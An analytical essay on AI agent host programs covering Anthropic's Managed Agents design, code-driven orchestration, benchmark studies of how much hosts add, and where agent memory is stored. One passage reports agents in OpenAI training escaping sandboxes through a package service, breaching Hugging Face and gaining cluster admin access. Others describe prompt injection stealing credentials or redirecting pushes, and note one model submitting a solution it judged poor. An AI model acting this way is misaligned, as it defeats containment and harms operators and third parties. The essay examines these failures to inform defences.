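Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps records and credentials outside the model while leaving most decisions about the work to Claude. The first version put the session log, the agent loop and the sandbox in one container, a packaged environment for running software. If the container failed, the session was lost. If it stopped responding, engineers could not tell a bug in the loop from a network fault, and investigating meant opening a container that often held a customer's data. Code that Claude generated also ran alongside the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment.

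Anthropic then separated the loop, the log and the sandbox. The loop writes each event to the log and keeps nothing that has to survive a crash. It calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a name and an input and receiving text back.

If the sandbox fails while the agent is running the developer's tests, the loop reports the failure to Claude as a tool error. If Claude decides to try again, the service can create a new sandbox from a standard recipe. If the loop itself crashes, its replacement resumes from the log.

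The log can still miss an action that took place. If the loop crashes after sending a push but before logging the result, its replacement cannot tell from the log whether the push succeeded and would have to check with the repository service. Lo and colleagues' proof excludes this case by assuming that nothing crashes and that the audit record is complete.

Anthropic's service has two ways of using credentials without giving them to Claude. For a code repository, the service uses the access token to copy the repository when it sets up the sandbox, and configures the connection so that Claude can push and pull without handling the token. For other tools, the service keeps credentials in a vault outside the sandbox. Claude sends its request to a proxy, which fetches the credential from the vault and calls the outside service. The loop never receives the credential either, so Anthropic has restricted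 part of its own host program as well as the model.

This arrangement protects the token from theft but not from misuse. An attacker who redirects the agent may still get it to push a harmful change through the proper connection, much as the Tymshare customer got the compiler to overwrite the billing file. Someone has to limit which branches the agent can change, or require approval for the push.

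Within these limits, Claude still decides whether it needs a sandbox, whether to retry after a failure and, when several environments are available, where to send each piece of work. Anthropic started with a single environment because earlier models could not manage several. A stronger model was therefore given more choices without gaining access to the credentials.

The log also keeps details that compaction may remove from the context window. If one of them matters later, the loop can fetch the events leading up to a particular action and show them to Claude again. Anthropic could not predict what future models would need, so it left the selection and arrangement of this material to the loop, which it can replace easily without changing the stored events.

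Separating the parts also made the service faster, because a session no longer waits for a container it may never use. Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first piece of a response fell by roughly 60%, and the 95th-percentile wait by more than 90%. These are the company's own figures, comparing its product with an earlier design, but they suggest that keeping storage outside need not make an agent slower.

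### Giving the program control of every step

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the host program should keep orchestration too. In their approach, called Agentic Programming, ordinary code runs the workflow and calls the model only when a step needs reasoning or generated text. They consider the usual agent loop a category error. Code can repeat a step exactly eight times or take a branch only when a condition holds, whereas a model samples its output and may not follow the same instructions.

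Qi and colleagues give the example of a program that fetches eight web pages, summarises each one and writes a report. A model that controls the loop might fetch one page twice, miss another or stop too soon. A three-line loop in code will visit each page once, leaving the model to write the summaries. They accept that a stronger model makes fewer errors per step, but those errors still add up over a long task.

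Running the workflow in code can also shorten the model's input. Suppose function A calls function B, which asks the model to do task C and then task D. For task D, the model receives the context from A and B and a one-line summary of C, without the intermediate work on C. The input's length depends on how deeply the calls are nested, not on how many steps the program has taken. The host keeps the full history for debugging.

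Qi and colleagues tested the approach by building an agent that operates a desktop computer and running it on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks. Using Claude Sonnet 4.6, their agent completed 86.8% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps. On the public leaderboard, the same model scores 72.1% with a limit of 100 steps, and the strongest competing system scores 80.4%.

The scores cover only three of OSWorld's domains: the Chrome browser, work across several applications and operating-system tasks. Qi and colleagues designed their agent for these three. They also took the competing scores from the leaderboard instead of running the other systems. The results show that a mostly code-driven agent can do very well on structured tasks, but they don't show how much of the gain came from moving control into code, because the systems may also differ in their tools, prompts and amount of work in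 a single step.

Even a cleaner experiment would provide little evidence about access. Within each call, Qi and colleagues let the model use any tool, prompt or skill that the task requires. A program could run every step in the right order while the model used one of those steps to send out a secret key. A developer who wants both reliable order and limited access has to build controls for each.

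### When host code is out of date or faulty

People who expect models to take over orchestration object that fixed control flow becomes outdated. Lance Martin's research assistant, for example, kept writing its reports in parallel after the reason for doing so had gone. Qi and colleagues reply that their workflow need not be fixed in advance, because the program can let the model choose the next stage, and a function that the model invokes can contain further model calls. They also accept that the model may be better at orchestrating open-ended research with no known structure. But Martin thought he knew the structure of a research report when he divided it into sections. A developer can misjudge the structure of a task, or choose one that suits the current model but not the next.

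Storage depends less on assumptions about the model's skill, since an event log works regardless of how skilled the model is. Anthropic compares its interfaces to the operating-system command for reading a file, which works the same way on a 1970s disk and a modern drive.

Permission rules go out of date. The developer of a phone app can usually list the permissions it needs in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, but a user can give an agent a new task every hour and change the task halfway through. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as an open research problem. If the rules block too much legitimate work, users may start approving requests without reading them. Still, an outdated rule is a reason for someone with the right authority to revise it, not for the agent to revise it alone.

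The objection that host code has its own faults is harder to answer. During OpenAI's internal training and evaluation in July 2026, with some of the models' safeguards disabled and no outside attacker directing them, agents discovered how to misuse a shared service for downloading software packages. They used it to reach the internet and to pass messages between sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

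*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete mediation. OpenAI had restricted direct connections, but the package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf. The paper concludes that OpenAI's containment was faulty and that the incident does not show containment to be impossible. This is a fair reading of one incident, but a defender could explain any breach that way afterward. The paper also acknowledges that complete containment is difficult to build and validate, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services. The incident fits Lee's warning that a capable enough agent will find a gap, so host code has to meet a higher standard as models get stronger.

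Smaller systems have limits too. Lo and colleagues' kernel cannot protect against a malicious tool that it has already approved, or against an attacker who takes over the computer it runs on. Jin and colleagues claim no formal safety guarantee for Agentao. Storage outside the model can also spread mistakes. Zhou and colleagues describe how a poisoned memory can lead to a flawed procedure, whose results then go back into memory as if they were evidence.

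Developers have a better chance of repairing the checks if they keep them outside the model. After the `ping` attack, a developer could block network lookups of unknown addresses from the sandbox and test the new rule without involving a model. If the rule works and nothing else in the enforcement changes, it only removes options from the agent, so everything previously forbidden stays forbidden. The rule will also apply to the next model. Training the current model to refuse similar requests might prevent attacks that the rule does not cover, but developers would have to retest those refusals each time the model changed.

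## What measurements show about better models and orchestration

If models are taking over orchestration, the host program should have less and less effect on how well an agent does its tasks. Researchers can check this by running the same model in different host programs and comparing the scores. Some have found no detectable difference, while others have found gaps of more than 50 points. The results differ partly because the researchers compared different hosts, models and tasks.

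### How to measure what a host adds

Let S(m, h) be the average score of model m on a fixed set of tasks when it runs inside host program h. The gain from the host is then

G(m) = S(m, full host) − S(m, minimal host)

A minimal host might be just the plain agent loop. A full host adds functions such as planning steps, retries or checks on finished work. If a model scores 50% in the plain loop and 70% in the full host, G is 20 points. If models are taking over the host's functions, G should fall as the models improve, provided the tasks stay the same.

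A large gain for one model doesn't refute this prediction, and a small gain doesn't confirm it. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of host programs on medical tasks, separates the variation in scores into effects of the model, the host, the interaction between the two, and chance differences between repeated runs. Leaving chance aside, one can write the score as

S(m, h) = μ + a(m) + b(h) + c(m, h)

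Here μ is the overall average, a(m) is how far model m sits above or below it, b(h) is the same for the host, and c(m, h) is the extra effect of that particular pairing. Subtracting one host's score from the other's cancels μ and a(m):

G(m) = [b(full) − b(minimal)] + [c(m, full) − c(m, minimal)]

G can differ between models only through the pairing terms, c. A test for absorption therefore needs several models of different strengths, each run in both hosts.

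Even that design can mislead, because scores cannot exceed 100%. Suppose a host prevents half of any model's failures. It would raise a weak model's score from 40% to 70% and a strong model's from 90% to 95%. G would drop from 30 points to 5, even though the host prevented the same share of failures for both.

A model may also need some ability before it can use what the host provides. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly rewrite the host program around a fixed model, and tested the results on DeepPlanning, a benchmark of multi-day travel planning scored from 0 to 1. Four of the eight models gained between 0.05 and 0.14, but three weak models, whose finished plans scored 0.13 to 0.17 at the start, gained nothing measurable. G could therefore rise with ability before it falls.

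The scoring on DeepPlanning shows one way a better model can gain more from the same host program. A task scores zero if the agent delivers no plan, so the average score is the share of plans delivered multiplied by their average quality. A host that raises delivery from 60% to 90% adds 0.09 for a model whose plans average 0.3, and 0.24 for one whose plans average 0.8. The better model would not gain more if it already delivered nearly every plan without the host's help.

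Another complication is that models often work best in the host they trained in, as Lee noted. If a model trained in the full host, G will include the benefit of familiar tool descriptions and context layout, so it could stay high even if the model no longer needed the host's extra functions.

### Comparisons that found little difference

The clearest null result comes from METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), which tested commercial products as hosts. METR, which evaluates AI systems' abilities, measures the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. It usually runs models in two general-purpose hosts of its own, and people had suggested that commercial products would do much better.

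Neither Claude Code nor Codex performed significantly differently, in the statistical sense, from the METR host it was compared with. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which are random redraws of the results that show how much they might vary by chance. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other host, Triframe, in 14.5% of samples.

Only the Claude comparison comes close to measuring G, because Triframe is far from minimal. Before every action, Triframe makes one model call for advice, several to propose actions and several more to rate the proposals. Codex runs a simpler loop with longer instructions. METR's preliminary measurements also suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 does better in Triframe. Triframe's extra structure may have helped GPT-5 and held back Opus 4.5, even though the two models are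 of roughly the same generation.

The tests also ran the commercial hosts, Claude Code and Codex, without the human check-ins they normally get. GPT-5 often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway. METR quadrupled Claude Code's token budget in case it needed more, but the preliminary result barely changed.

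Latent Space reports a similar finding from Scale AI's coding benchmark, SWE-Atlas. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 2.5 points higher in Claude Code than in SWE-Agent, a generic host, while GPT-5.2 scored higher in SWE-Agent. Both differences were within the margin of error.

### Comparisons that found large differences

The figure people quote most often against these results is a 23.8-point gap between host programs, which Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) report in *Harness-Bench*. They ran eight models in six hosts on 106 office, coding and data tasks, each in an offline sandbox. Averaged over all eight models, the hosts' scores ranged from 52.4 for OpenClaw to 76.2 for NanoBot. McAteer mistakenly describes this as the range for a single model. Some hosts did much better overall, but the averages don't show how much the choice of host mattered for the strongest models.

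The gap also does not measure G, since none of the six hosts was a bare loop. Yao and colleagues kept each host's own prompts, tool formats and recovery rules, so they cannot attribute the difference to any one of these. Part of each score also comes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged how well the agent had worked, but this is not the main source of the gap, since task completion rates alone ranged from 60.0% to 81.6%.

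*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three hosts across five models. The experiment was preregistered, meaning that Starace published the predictions and plan before collecting data. GAIA is a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The baseline host was ReAct. The second host had the model plan the whole task before starting, and the third divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater.

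That figure excludes runs with a software fault in Anthropic's interface, which mostly affected Opus and Sonnet in the two structured hosts. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had an interactive browser instead of web search, and it had no text editor, so the comparison mixes the effect of planning with the effect of the tools. The two structured hosts shared the same tools, and for Opus their estimated advantages over ReAct were nearly equal.

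The host can also change which model scores higher. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) compares 66 pairings of model and host on three benchmarks of command-line and professional work. On one benchmark, Claude outscored GPT in the OpenHands host but scored lower in three others, by as much as 30 points. This conflicts with a study by Ndzomga, cited by Starace, in which scores shifted across 33 hosts but the rank order stayed stable. A team choosing a model from a leaderboard would need to know whether the leaderboard used a host like the team's.

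The gaps between hosts are largest with small models. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a host built for models that run on a laptop. On tasks that required the agent to produce a usable file, the small model gemma4:e2b scored 0.821 out of 1 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best of three other hosts. In many of the failures in the other hosts, the agent didn't do the work at all. In 21 of one host's 72 runs, the model never called a tool. With the smallest model, 53 of the 54 runs in the other hosts stopped within two minutes, although the agent had at least an hour and a half.

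Wang and Huang argue that a larger model keeps working and checks that a file exists when it needs to, while a small one needs instructions from the host to do so. This fits the absorption forecast. But they designed Mingbird for small models on Windows, while the competing hosts were built for large cloud models and Unix-style systems, so the gap also reflects how poorly those hosts suited the test.

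Developers who tune a host on a benchmark can unintentionally overstate its value. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites LangChain, a company that makes agent software, which raised its score on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model. Someone who tries many versions and keeps the best is partly selecting for luck. Tian and colleagues show that if K candidates each have random measurement error of typical size s, the winner's score will on average overstate its true value by at most s√(2 ln K). In their own experiments, choosing among 10 to 30 candidates after one run each could inflate the winner's score by 0.05 to 0.06, nearly half the size of a real gain, so they ran the winner again before recording its score.

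Scores also leave out cost. On the harder GAIA questions, ReAct averaged 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 6.4 for the host that planned first. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, planning first was the most accurate option in the study, at 86%, and the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer. A customer might keep such a host even if a better model eliminated its accuracy advantage.

### Whether the gain shrinks as models improve

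Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the host, but this seemed to hold only on the easier GAIA questions. On those, the gap between the best and worst host was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest of Anthropic's three models, 13 for Sonnet, and 3 for Opus, the strongest. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

The results on the easy questions are weaker evidence for absorption than they appear, because the gap between the best and worst hosts reflects harm as well as help. Haiku's gap was large because its accuracy fell to about 23% in the host that planned first, well below its score in the plain loop. Haiku was bad at carrying out a plan written in advance. G was therefore negative for Haiku in that host, so the shrinking gap does not show that stronger models outgrew help that weaker ones needed.

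The results on the hard questions are also difficult to use as evidence against absorption, because Starace turned off the models' reasoning mode, partly to control costs. Planning at length before acting is one of the functions models had already taken over from host code. With reasoning off, a host that supplies a plan may be restoring an ability the model would otherwise have had. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with reasoning on and the same tools in all three hosts.

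Context management made a large difference to one strong model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. According to McAteer, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% by keeping the model's earlier reasoning in its context and adding compaction.

That is a gain of 25 points, which nearly tripled the score. A single model's result can't show a trend, and even with a second model, the trend might depend on whether gains are measured in points or as ratios. If a stronger model rose from 60% to 90%, its gain would be larger in points, at 30, but its new score would be only 1.5 times the old one.

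Host programs can also take on new functions when tasks get harder. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes Danus, a host that organises several agents into something like a research group. When stronger models arrived, its developers redesigned it as Pharos, with numerical tools and a shared board for tracking approaches. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a known result in algebraic geometry, even with an expert's guidance. In Pharos, the same model found one in 20 hours without human help.

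Liu, who works on these systems, chose the cases and reports no success rate over a fixed set of problems. Pharos may also have used far more computation than the model alone. Still, the example shows how better models could absorb the work of host code on older tasks while developers keep writing host code for harder ones.

### Training the host's gain into the model

Tian and colleagues tested absorption more directly by training a model on work it had done in a better host, then returning it to the original host. They used two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. For each one, another model improved the original host over several rounds. They then used successful runs from the improved host to train LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. Finally, they ran the original and trained models in both hosts on 72 tasks not used in the tuning.

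| Model | Score in original host | Score in improved host | Gain from improved host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.133 |
| 4B, after training | 0.290 | 0.379 | 0.089 |
| 9B, before training | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.119 |
| 9B, after training | 0.454 | 0.449 | −0.005 |

After training, the 9B model no longer gained from the improved host. It did as well in the original host as the untrained model had done in the improved one. For the 4B model, training and the improved host both helped. The host's gain was smaller after training, but the drop was too small to distinguish confidently from noise. Tian and colleagues also trained a 9B adapter on the same runs with the model's outputs shuffled among them. It scored well below the untrained model, so the improvement came from the content of the runs and not from extra training as such.

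The original host already kept a record of the task's state and checked the agent's work before letting it finish. The experiment therefore shows that a model can take over what the improvements to a host did, but not that it can replace the whole host.

It also failed on WebArena-Lite, which tests agents on websites. The improved host raised the 9B model's score on unseen tasks from 0.256 to 0.344. After the model was trained, the improved host still added about 0.10. Most of the improvement during development had come from a single edit that kept the last two web pages in the context instead of one. Training could teach the model how to use two pages, but the original host still gave it only one.

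Tian and colleagues conclude that training can build changes in a model's behavior into the model itself, while changes to its input stay in the host program. The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, so this is more a hypothesis than a rule, but it is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 result, where OpenAI changed how much of the model's earlier reasoning was available to it.

### Which parts of a host matter

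Researchers can also add or remove parts of a host to see which functions a model still needs. For the 9B model on DeepPlanning, Tian and colleagues found that the valuable parts were a ledger of the current task's state and a file of lessons from earlier runs. Removing the lessons lowered the score by 0.076 on unseen tasks, and removing the ledger, along with some controls that relied on it, lowered it by 0.145. Removing a compulsory checkpoint, a check before finishing or a set of hard blocks on certain actions, one at a time, made no measurable difference.

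Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, found almost the reverse on ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science tasks. Their baseline agent scored 51.67 out of 100. Adding a memory of past episodes alone raised the score to 53.83, adding control over execution alone raised it to 64.33, and adding both raised it to 64.62.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies gave the agents different kinds of help. The ScienceWorld memory retrieved episodes from earlier attempts, whereas the DeepPlanning ledger tracked the task in progress. The execution control in ScienceWorld checked each proposed action against those the game currently allowed and dropped about 20 invalid actions per episode. The agent, which used a 7-billion-parameter model for planning, evidently had trouble proposing valid moves. The 9B model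 on DeepPlanning was already delivering 97% of its plans, so a check for unfinished work had few unfinished plans to catch.

The 4B model delivered far fewer plans in the original host, and the same kind of check did matter for it. Without the check, the share of plans delivered on unseen tasks fell from 88% to 73%. Wang and Huang likewise found that turning off five of Mingbird's six interventions at the end of a task reduced performance by 0.152. Putting the same instruction in the prompt didn't close the gap. Apparently, a small model can fail to check its work even when the prompt tells it to, which is a reason to make the host check.

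A part's apparent value also depends on how researchers test it. On DeepPlanning, the ledger had no measurable effect on its own, but together with lessons it added 0.092 on unseen tasks. The ledger would therefore look useless if researchers added it to a bare agent, but essential if they removed it from the full system. Allowing more use of a helpful part can also hurt performance. In ScienceWorld, a separate model call suggested corrections when the agent got stuck, and raising the limit on these calls from three to six cut the score from 64.33 to 52.95.

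All of these findings come from small models. They make it plausible that as a model improves, it stops needing the host program's functions one at a time, starting with those that guard against mistakes it no longer makes. Even if the findings hold up, they can't show which functions a model like GPT-6 Astra still needs.

### Why task scores say little about permission checks

The execution control in ScienceWorld filters out moves that the game would have rejected anyway. A permission check, by contrast, blocks an action that would work, such as deleting a colleague's files, because the agent has no right to take it. So neither the ScienceWorld result nor the weak effect of the hard blocks on DeepPlanning is evidence for or against permission checks.

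Harness-Bench checks for security violations, including unauthorised access and exposed secrets. But all six hosts scored 100.0% for security, as did Codex, which ran the same tasks separately. Yao and colleagues enabled only the tools and permissions that the tasks required, and ran everything in offline sandboxes. The scores therefore don't show which host would have stopped an attack.

The study's 5,194 runs, even with no violations, are also too few to rule out a low violation rate. If an event never happens in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate is about 3/n, which here is roughly one run in 1,700. A service handling a million similar tasks a day could have nearly 600 violations daily without contradicting the benchmark, and attackers would presumably raise the rate.

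Average scores also understate the damage from security failures. An agent that breaks a security rule on Harness-Bench scores zero for that task. If it exposed a secret in one of the 106 tasks and completed the others perfectly, it would still score just over 99. The company whose secret was exposed might lose more than it gained from all the completed work. On ordinary tasks, a correct permission check can't raise the score, and it can lower the score if it interferes with the work.

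Starace cites a study by Gringras that addresses safety more directly. Across 62,808 evaluations of six models, the host had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same. The study measured how models respond on safety benchmarks, not how well permission checks work. To measure the value of a permission check, researchers would have to attack the same agent with the check on and off, and count both the harmful actions that get through and the legitimate ones it blocks.

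### Host programs written by models

So far, G has compared a model with code that someone else supplied. In *Harness²*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model, Claude Opus 4.8, edit the host programs for two others, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose weights stayed fixed. Claude could change eight parts of each program: the system prompt, guardrails, memory, skills, tool guidance, scripts, helper agents and a plug-in that runs between steps.

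The agent first attempts each new task in the existing host. The editing model then proposes two revised hosts, one to fix general weaknesses such as poor planning and one to suit the task's field, and the agent attempts the task in both. Without seeing the correct answer, the editing model compares the attempts, combines the changes that seem to have helped, and runs the task again in the combined host. It then saves the adopted host and any lessons in a library for later tasks.

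A single round of this raised scores by up to 11.5 points on WorkBuddy-Bench, a test of office, web and coding work, and by up to 4.5 points on JobBench, which uses longer professional tasks. It also requires four attempts at each task, while an ordinary agent makes one. Because the editor reads the earlier attempts before writing the new host, it can put some of what the agent learned about the task into the memory or skill files, so some of the gain may come from extra work on the problem rather than from a generally better host.

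The formula now depends on two models: the worker, which does the task, and the editor, which writes the host program. A better worker may need less help, but a better editor may supply more useful help, so G can rise without the worker becoming more dependent. Xu and colleagues also found gains when the same model filled both roles. In that case there is still a host program, but the model improves its own results by writing the code instead of a human engineer.

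This weakens the distinction between model and host as a description of who makes the decisions. It has less effect on the distinction as a description of where things run, because the edited files are still outside the model's weights and the host still executes the actions. The change is in who sets the host's rules, and someone has to decide which of those rules the editor may change.

Tian and colleagues made that distinction in their own experiments. The editing model could rewrite prompts, tools and policies, including the checks that proved to have little effect on the score. But it had no access to the settings that determined what the experiment measured, and it could not accept its own edits. Fixed tests rejected any edit that lowered the average score by more than 0.02 or made the agent much more likely to repeat itself or fail to deliver. None of those tests concerned access,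 so an edit that widened the agent's permissions and raised its score would have passed unless the editing model had also been denied control of permissions.

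## Where an agent's lasting memory should be kept

When an agent remembers that a user dislikes long reports, the memory could be a line in a text file, part of an encrypted summary or a small change to the model's weights. The model may have chosen to keep the memory in any of these cases, but where it is stored determines who can read it, correct it, delete it or move it to another company's model.

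The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a progression from memory systems run by hand-written rules and prompts, to systems that use reinforcement learning for some memory operations, to systems that learn the whole design. It concludes that models are gradually internalising memory management. But managing memory is largely a matter of selecting records, which a model can learn to do without holding the records itself.

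### Six mechanisms

The mechanisms below run roughly from the least to the most work done by the model.

In host-selected retrieval, the host program searches a store of past records and puts the best matches into the context before it calls the model. The model receives no other records from the store. The search rule can also be learned. *Memory as a Controlled Process* (2026) adds a small controller outside the language model, which tries different memory operations and learns from whether the task succeeded, while the language model's weights stay the same.

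With memory tools, the model issues requests to write, search or change records, and the host carries them out. This design originated with MemGPT, a 2023 system by Packer and colleagues. Operating systems move data between a small working memory and a large disk, and MemGPT adapted this idea by letting the model call functions that moved text in and out of its context window. Anthropic's current memory tool lets Claude write to files that later sessions can read. In May 2026 Anthropic added "dreaming", which SiliconANGLE (2026) describes as a scheduled process in which agents extract patterns from earlier sessions and their memory stores. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, memory launched as a public beta and dreaming as a research preview.

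In one design, the host keeps the whole history as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the history, split it into pieces and call a model on each piece.

With a very long context window, the host sends the entire history with every call. Nobody selects what to include until the window is full, and the model finds the relevant parts as it processes the history.

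In trained compaction, the model learns to condense its history and continue from the shorter version, so most of the original text is no longer in its input.

An agent's memory can be kept in the model's weights by changing them during use. In test-time training, a program adjusts some of the weights using the material it is working on. Other designs train the model on its past sessions. The memory then needs no space in the context window, because it is stored in the weights that are used to compute every answer.

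| Mechanism | Who selects | Who stores | Who can read it | Correcting or deleting one item | Rolling back | Moving to another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-selected retrieval | Host | Host | Anyone with access to the store | Edit or delete the record | Restore an earlier version, if the host kept one | Easy, since the records are text |
| Memory tools | Model | Host | Anyone with access to the store | The model or a person edits the file | Restore an earlier version, if the host kept one | Easy, though another model may use the notes less well |
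| History queried by code | Model, through its code | Host | Anyone with access to the history | Edit the stored history | Restore an earlier copy | Easy, if the new model writes reliable code |
| Very long context | Nobody, until the window fills | Host or provider | Anyone with access to the text | Remove the passage before the next call | Send an earlier version | Easy, if the new window is large enough |
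| Trained compaction | Model | Host or provider | Only the provider's systems, if it encrypts the result | Add a correction, or rebuild from the original history | Return to an earlier compacted version | Only the original history moves easily |
| Changed weights | Training program or model | Whoever runs the model | Nobody directly; people can test behaviour | No separate item to edit | Restore saved weights | Only to a copy of the same model |

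The first four mechanisms all leave readable text, even though the model does much more of the selecting in some of them.

### Training a model to manage an outside store

*Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to manage a long-term store, its active context and a full record of the current task. The model can add, revise or delete entries in the store and fetch them into the context. It can also filter or summarise the context, or bring back an earlier piece of the task record. If a command is invalid, the system that executes the commands rejects it, leaves the memory unchanged and records the failure. Revising an entry creates a new version, and deleting one only marks it as deleted.

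Training is difficult because a correct answer at the end of a long task doesn't show which memory operations helped. A good note may become useful only many steps later, when the model retrieves it. Sun and colleagues therefore had one verifier, itself a model, score each operation during training, checking, for example, whether the evidence supported a note. Another verifier scored the finished task, including whether the final memory agreed with what the agent had seen. They tested the trained system, VerMem, without either verifier.

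The memory system VerMem was trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, and then tested on HotpotQA and four interactive or planning benchmarks. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average score was 28.05 without a memory system and 48.01 with VerMem. AgeMem, an earlier system that also learned its memory operations by reinforcement learning, scored 41.96. VerMem also reached a 40% success rate on three of the interactive benchmarks with 20% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than AgeMem.

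A version with the same memory operations but without the verifiers' feedback scored 41.76, about the same as AgeMem. Scoring the notes themselves had evidently done more to improve the model's note-keeping than rewarding its final answer. *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) similarly warns that rewards based on final answers do not directly constrain whether a memory is faithful, traceable or private. The model is not penalized for a wrong note that does not affect any answer. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) adds that a model trained to forget could delete information that matters for safety, and that it is hard to explain why the model chose a particular operation.

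VerMem starts every task with an empty memory, so the experiment doesn't test whether a note made during one task helps with another days later. Sun and colleagues also didn't establish how it handles conflicting, private or malicious material. *AtomMem* (2026), which trains a model to create, read, update and delete records, also resets the store for each task and treats it as part of the environment. The results are good evidence that a small model can learn to select what to remember, but they don't show whether it can keep a user's records in order for a year.

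### Searching the history with code

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) tested whether a model does better when the input text stays outside its context window. The model first receives only the text's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code to search or divide the text. The code can call another model on each piece and save the results in variables. The model sees only a short part of what the code prints, so the text doesn't fill its window.

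They tested GPT-5 on four kinds of task, comparing this method with putting the whole input in the context window and with summarising the input whenever the window filled.

| Task and input length | Whole input in context | Repeated compaction | Recursive language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a codebase, 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
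| Labelling and counting entries, 131,000 tokens | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 |
| Comparing every pair of entries, 32,000 tokens | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 |

The score of zero on the research questions is mainly due to input that didn't fit in the context window. On the pairs task the input did fit, so the compacting agent didn't need to summarise it and did no better than GPT-5 alone. GPT-5 could not compare all the entries even with every one in its context window.

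The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction, because Zhang and colleagues used the much weaker GPT-5-nano to write the summaries to save money, and none of the systems used a model trained for compaction. Keeping the text outside the window was enough, without recursion, for tasks that required finding something. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 64.0 on the codebase questions and 94.0 on the research questions using GPT-5 with the input in a file. It scored only 4.8 on the pairs task, which required comparing everything and went better when the code could make further model calls.

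A model can learn this skill through training. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 successful runs by a larger model on tasks unrelated to the tests, and its scores in the recursive setup rose by a median of 28.3%. Models that are weak at coding still struggle with the setup. Qwen3-Coder, which is larger than Qwen3-8B, often wrote code with syntax errors, and letting its calls make further recursive calls lowered its scores on several tasks.

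The model takes over searching the history, but a program still has to hold that history in a variable. The variable is lost if the programming environment closes, whereas Anthropic's session log would remain.

### Whether a long context window makes a store unnecessary

If a model's context window could hold everything an agent had ever seen, the host would not have to choose what to show it. Sumers and colleagues imagined GPT-N working this way, and windows are now large enough to test part of the idea. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) reports that Muse Ember, Meta's smallest model, has a window of a million tokens and costs $0.10 per million input tokens. Someone who exchanges 3,000 tokens a day with an agent would take about eleven months to fill that window.

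For that person, sending everything might be simpler than building a retrieval system. A call with a full window would cost ten cents, so a task with 300 such calls would cost $30. A store that picked out 20,000 relevant tokens for each call would cut this to 60 cents, though reusing computation from earlier calls would narrow the gap. Companies have far more text. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude worked with about 350,000 internal documents from the software company Stainless, or roughly 420 million tokens, which would fill Muse Ember's window 420 times.

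A model can't always use all the text that fits in its window. GPT-5's window held 272,000 tokens, and the model could reliably find a single phrase in a long text. Yet it scored 44.0 on the counting task at 131,000 tokens and almost zero on the pairs task at 32,000. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do much better. But recalling a user's preferences can be more like the counting task than like finding a single phrase. If the user has changed their mind three times, the model has to find every statement and work out which one still applies.

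Memory can also distract an agent from its task. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's memory research, reports that loading too much memory at the start of a session makes Claude follow instructions less well.

Stores also produce retrieval errors. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5 a keyword search tool for the 1,000 documents, it scored 51.0, compared with 91.3 when it wrote its own code. A long context window avoids this failure because no search step can leave out the relevant document.

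A context window holds text for only one call, so an agent can recover from a crash only if someone has stored a copy of that text. The provider can store it instead of the developer, but the developer then depends on how long the provider keeps it, which is a matter of minutes for Anthropic's message threads. A long enough window could remove the need to select which text to include, and may already have done so for light use, but the text would still have to be stored.

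### Compaction as a trained skill

OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) introduced the company's first model trained to work across several context windows through compaction, which the model repeats until it finishes the task. OpenAI says the model can work coherently over millions of tokens and has worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations.

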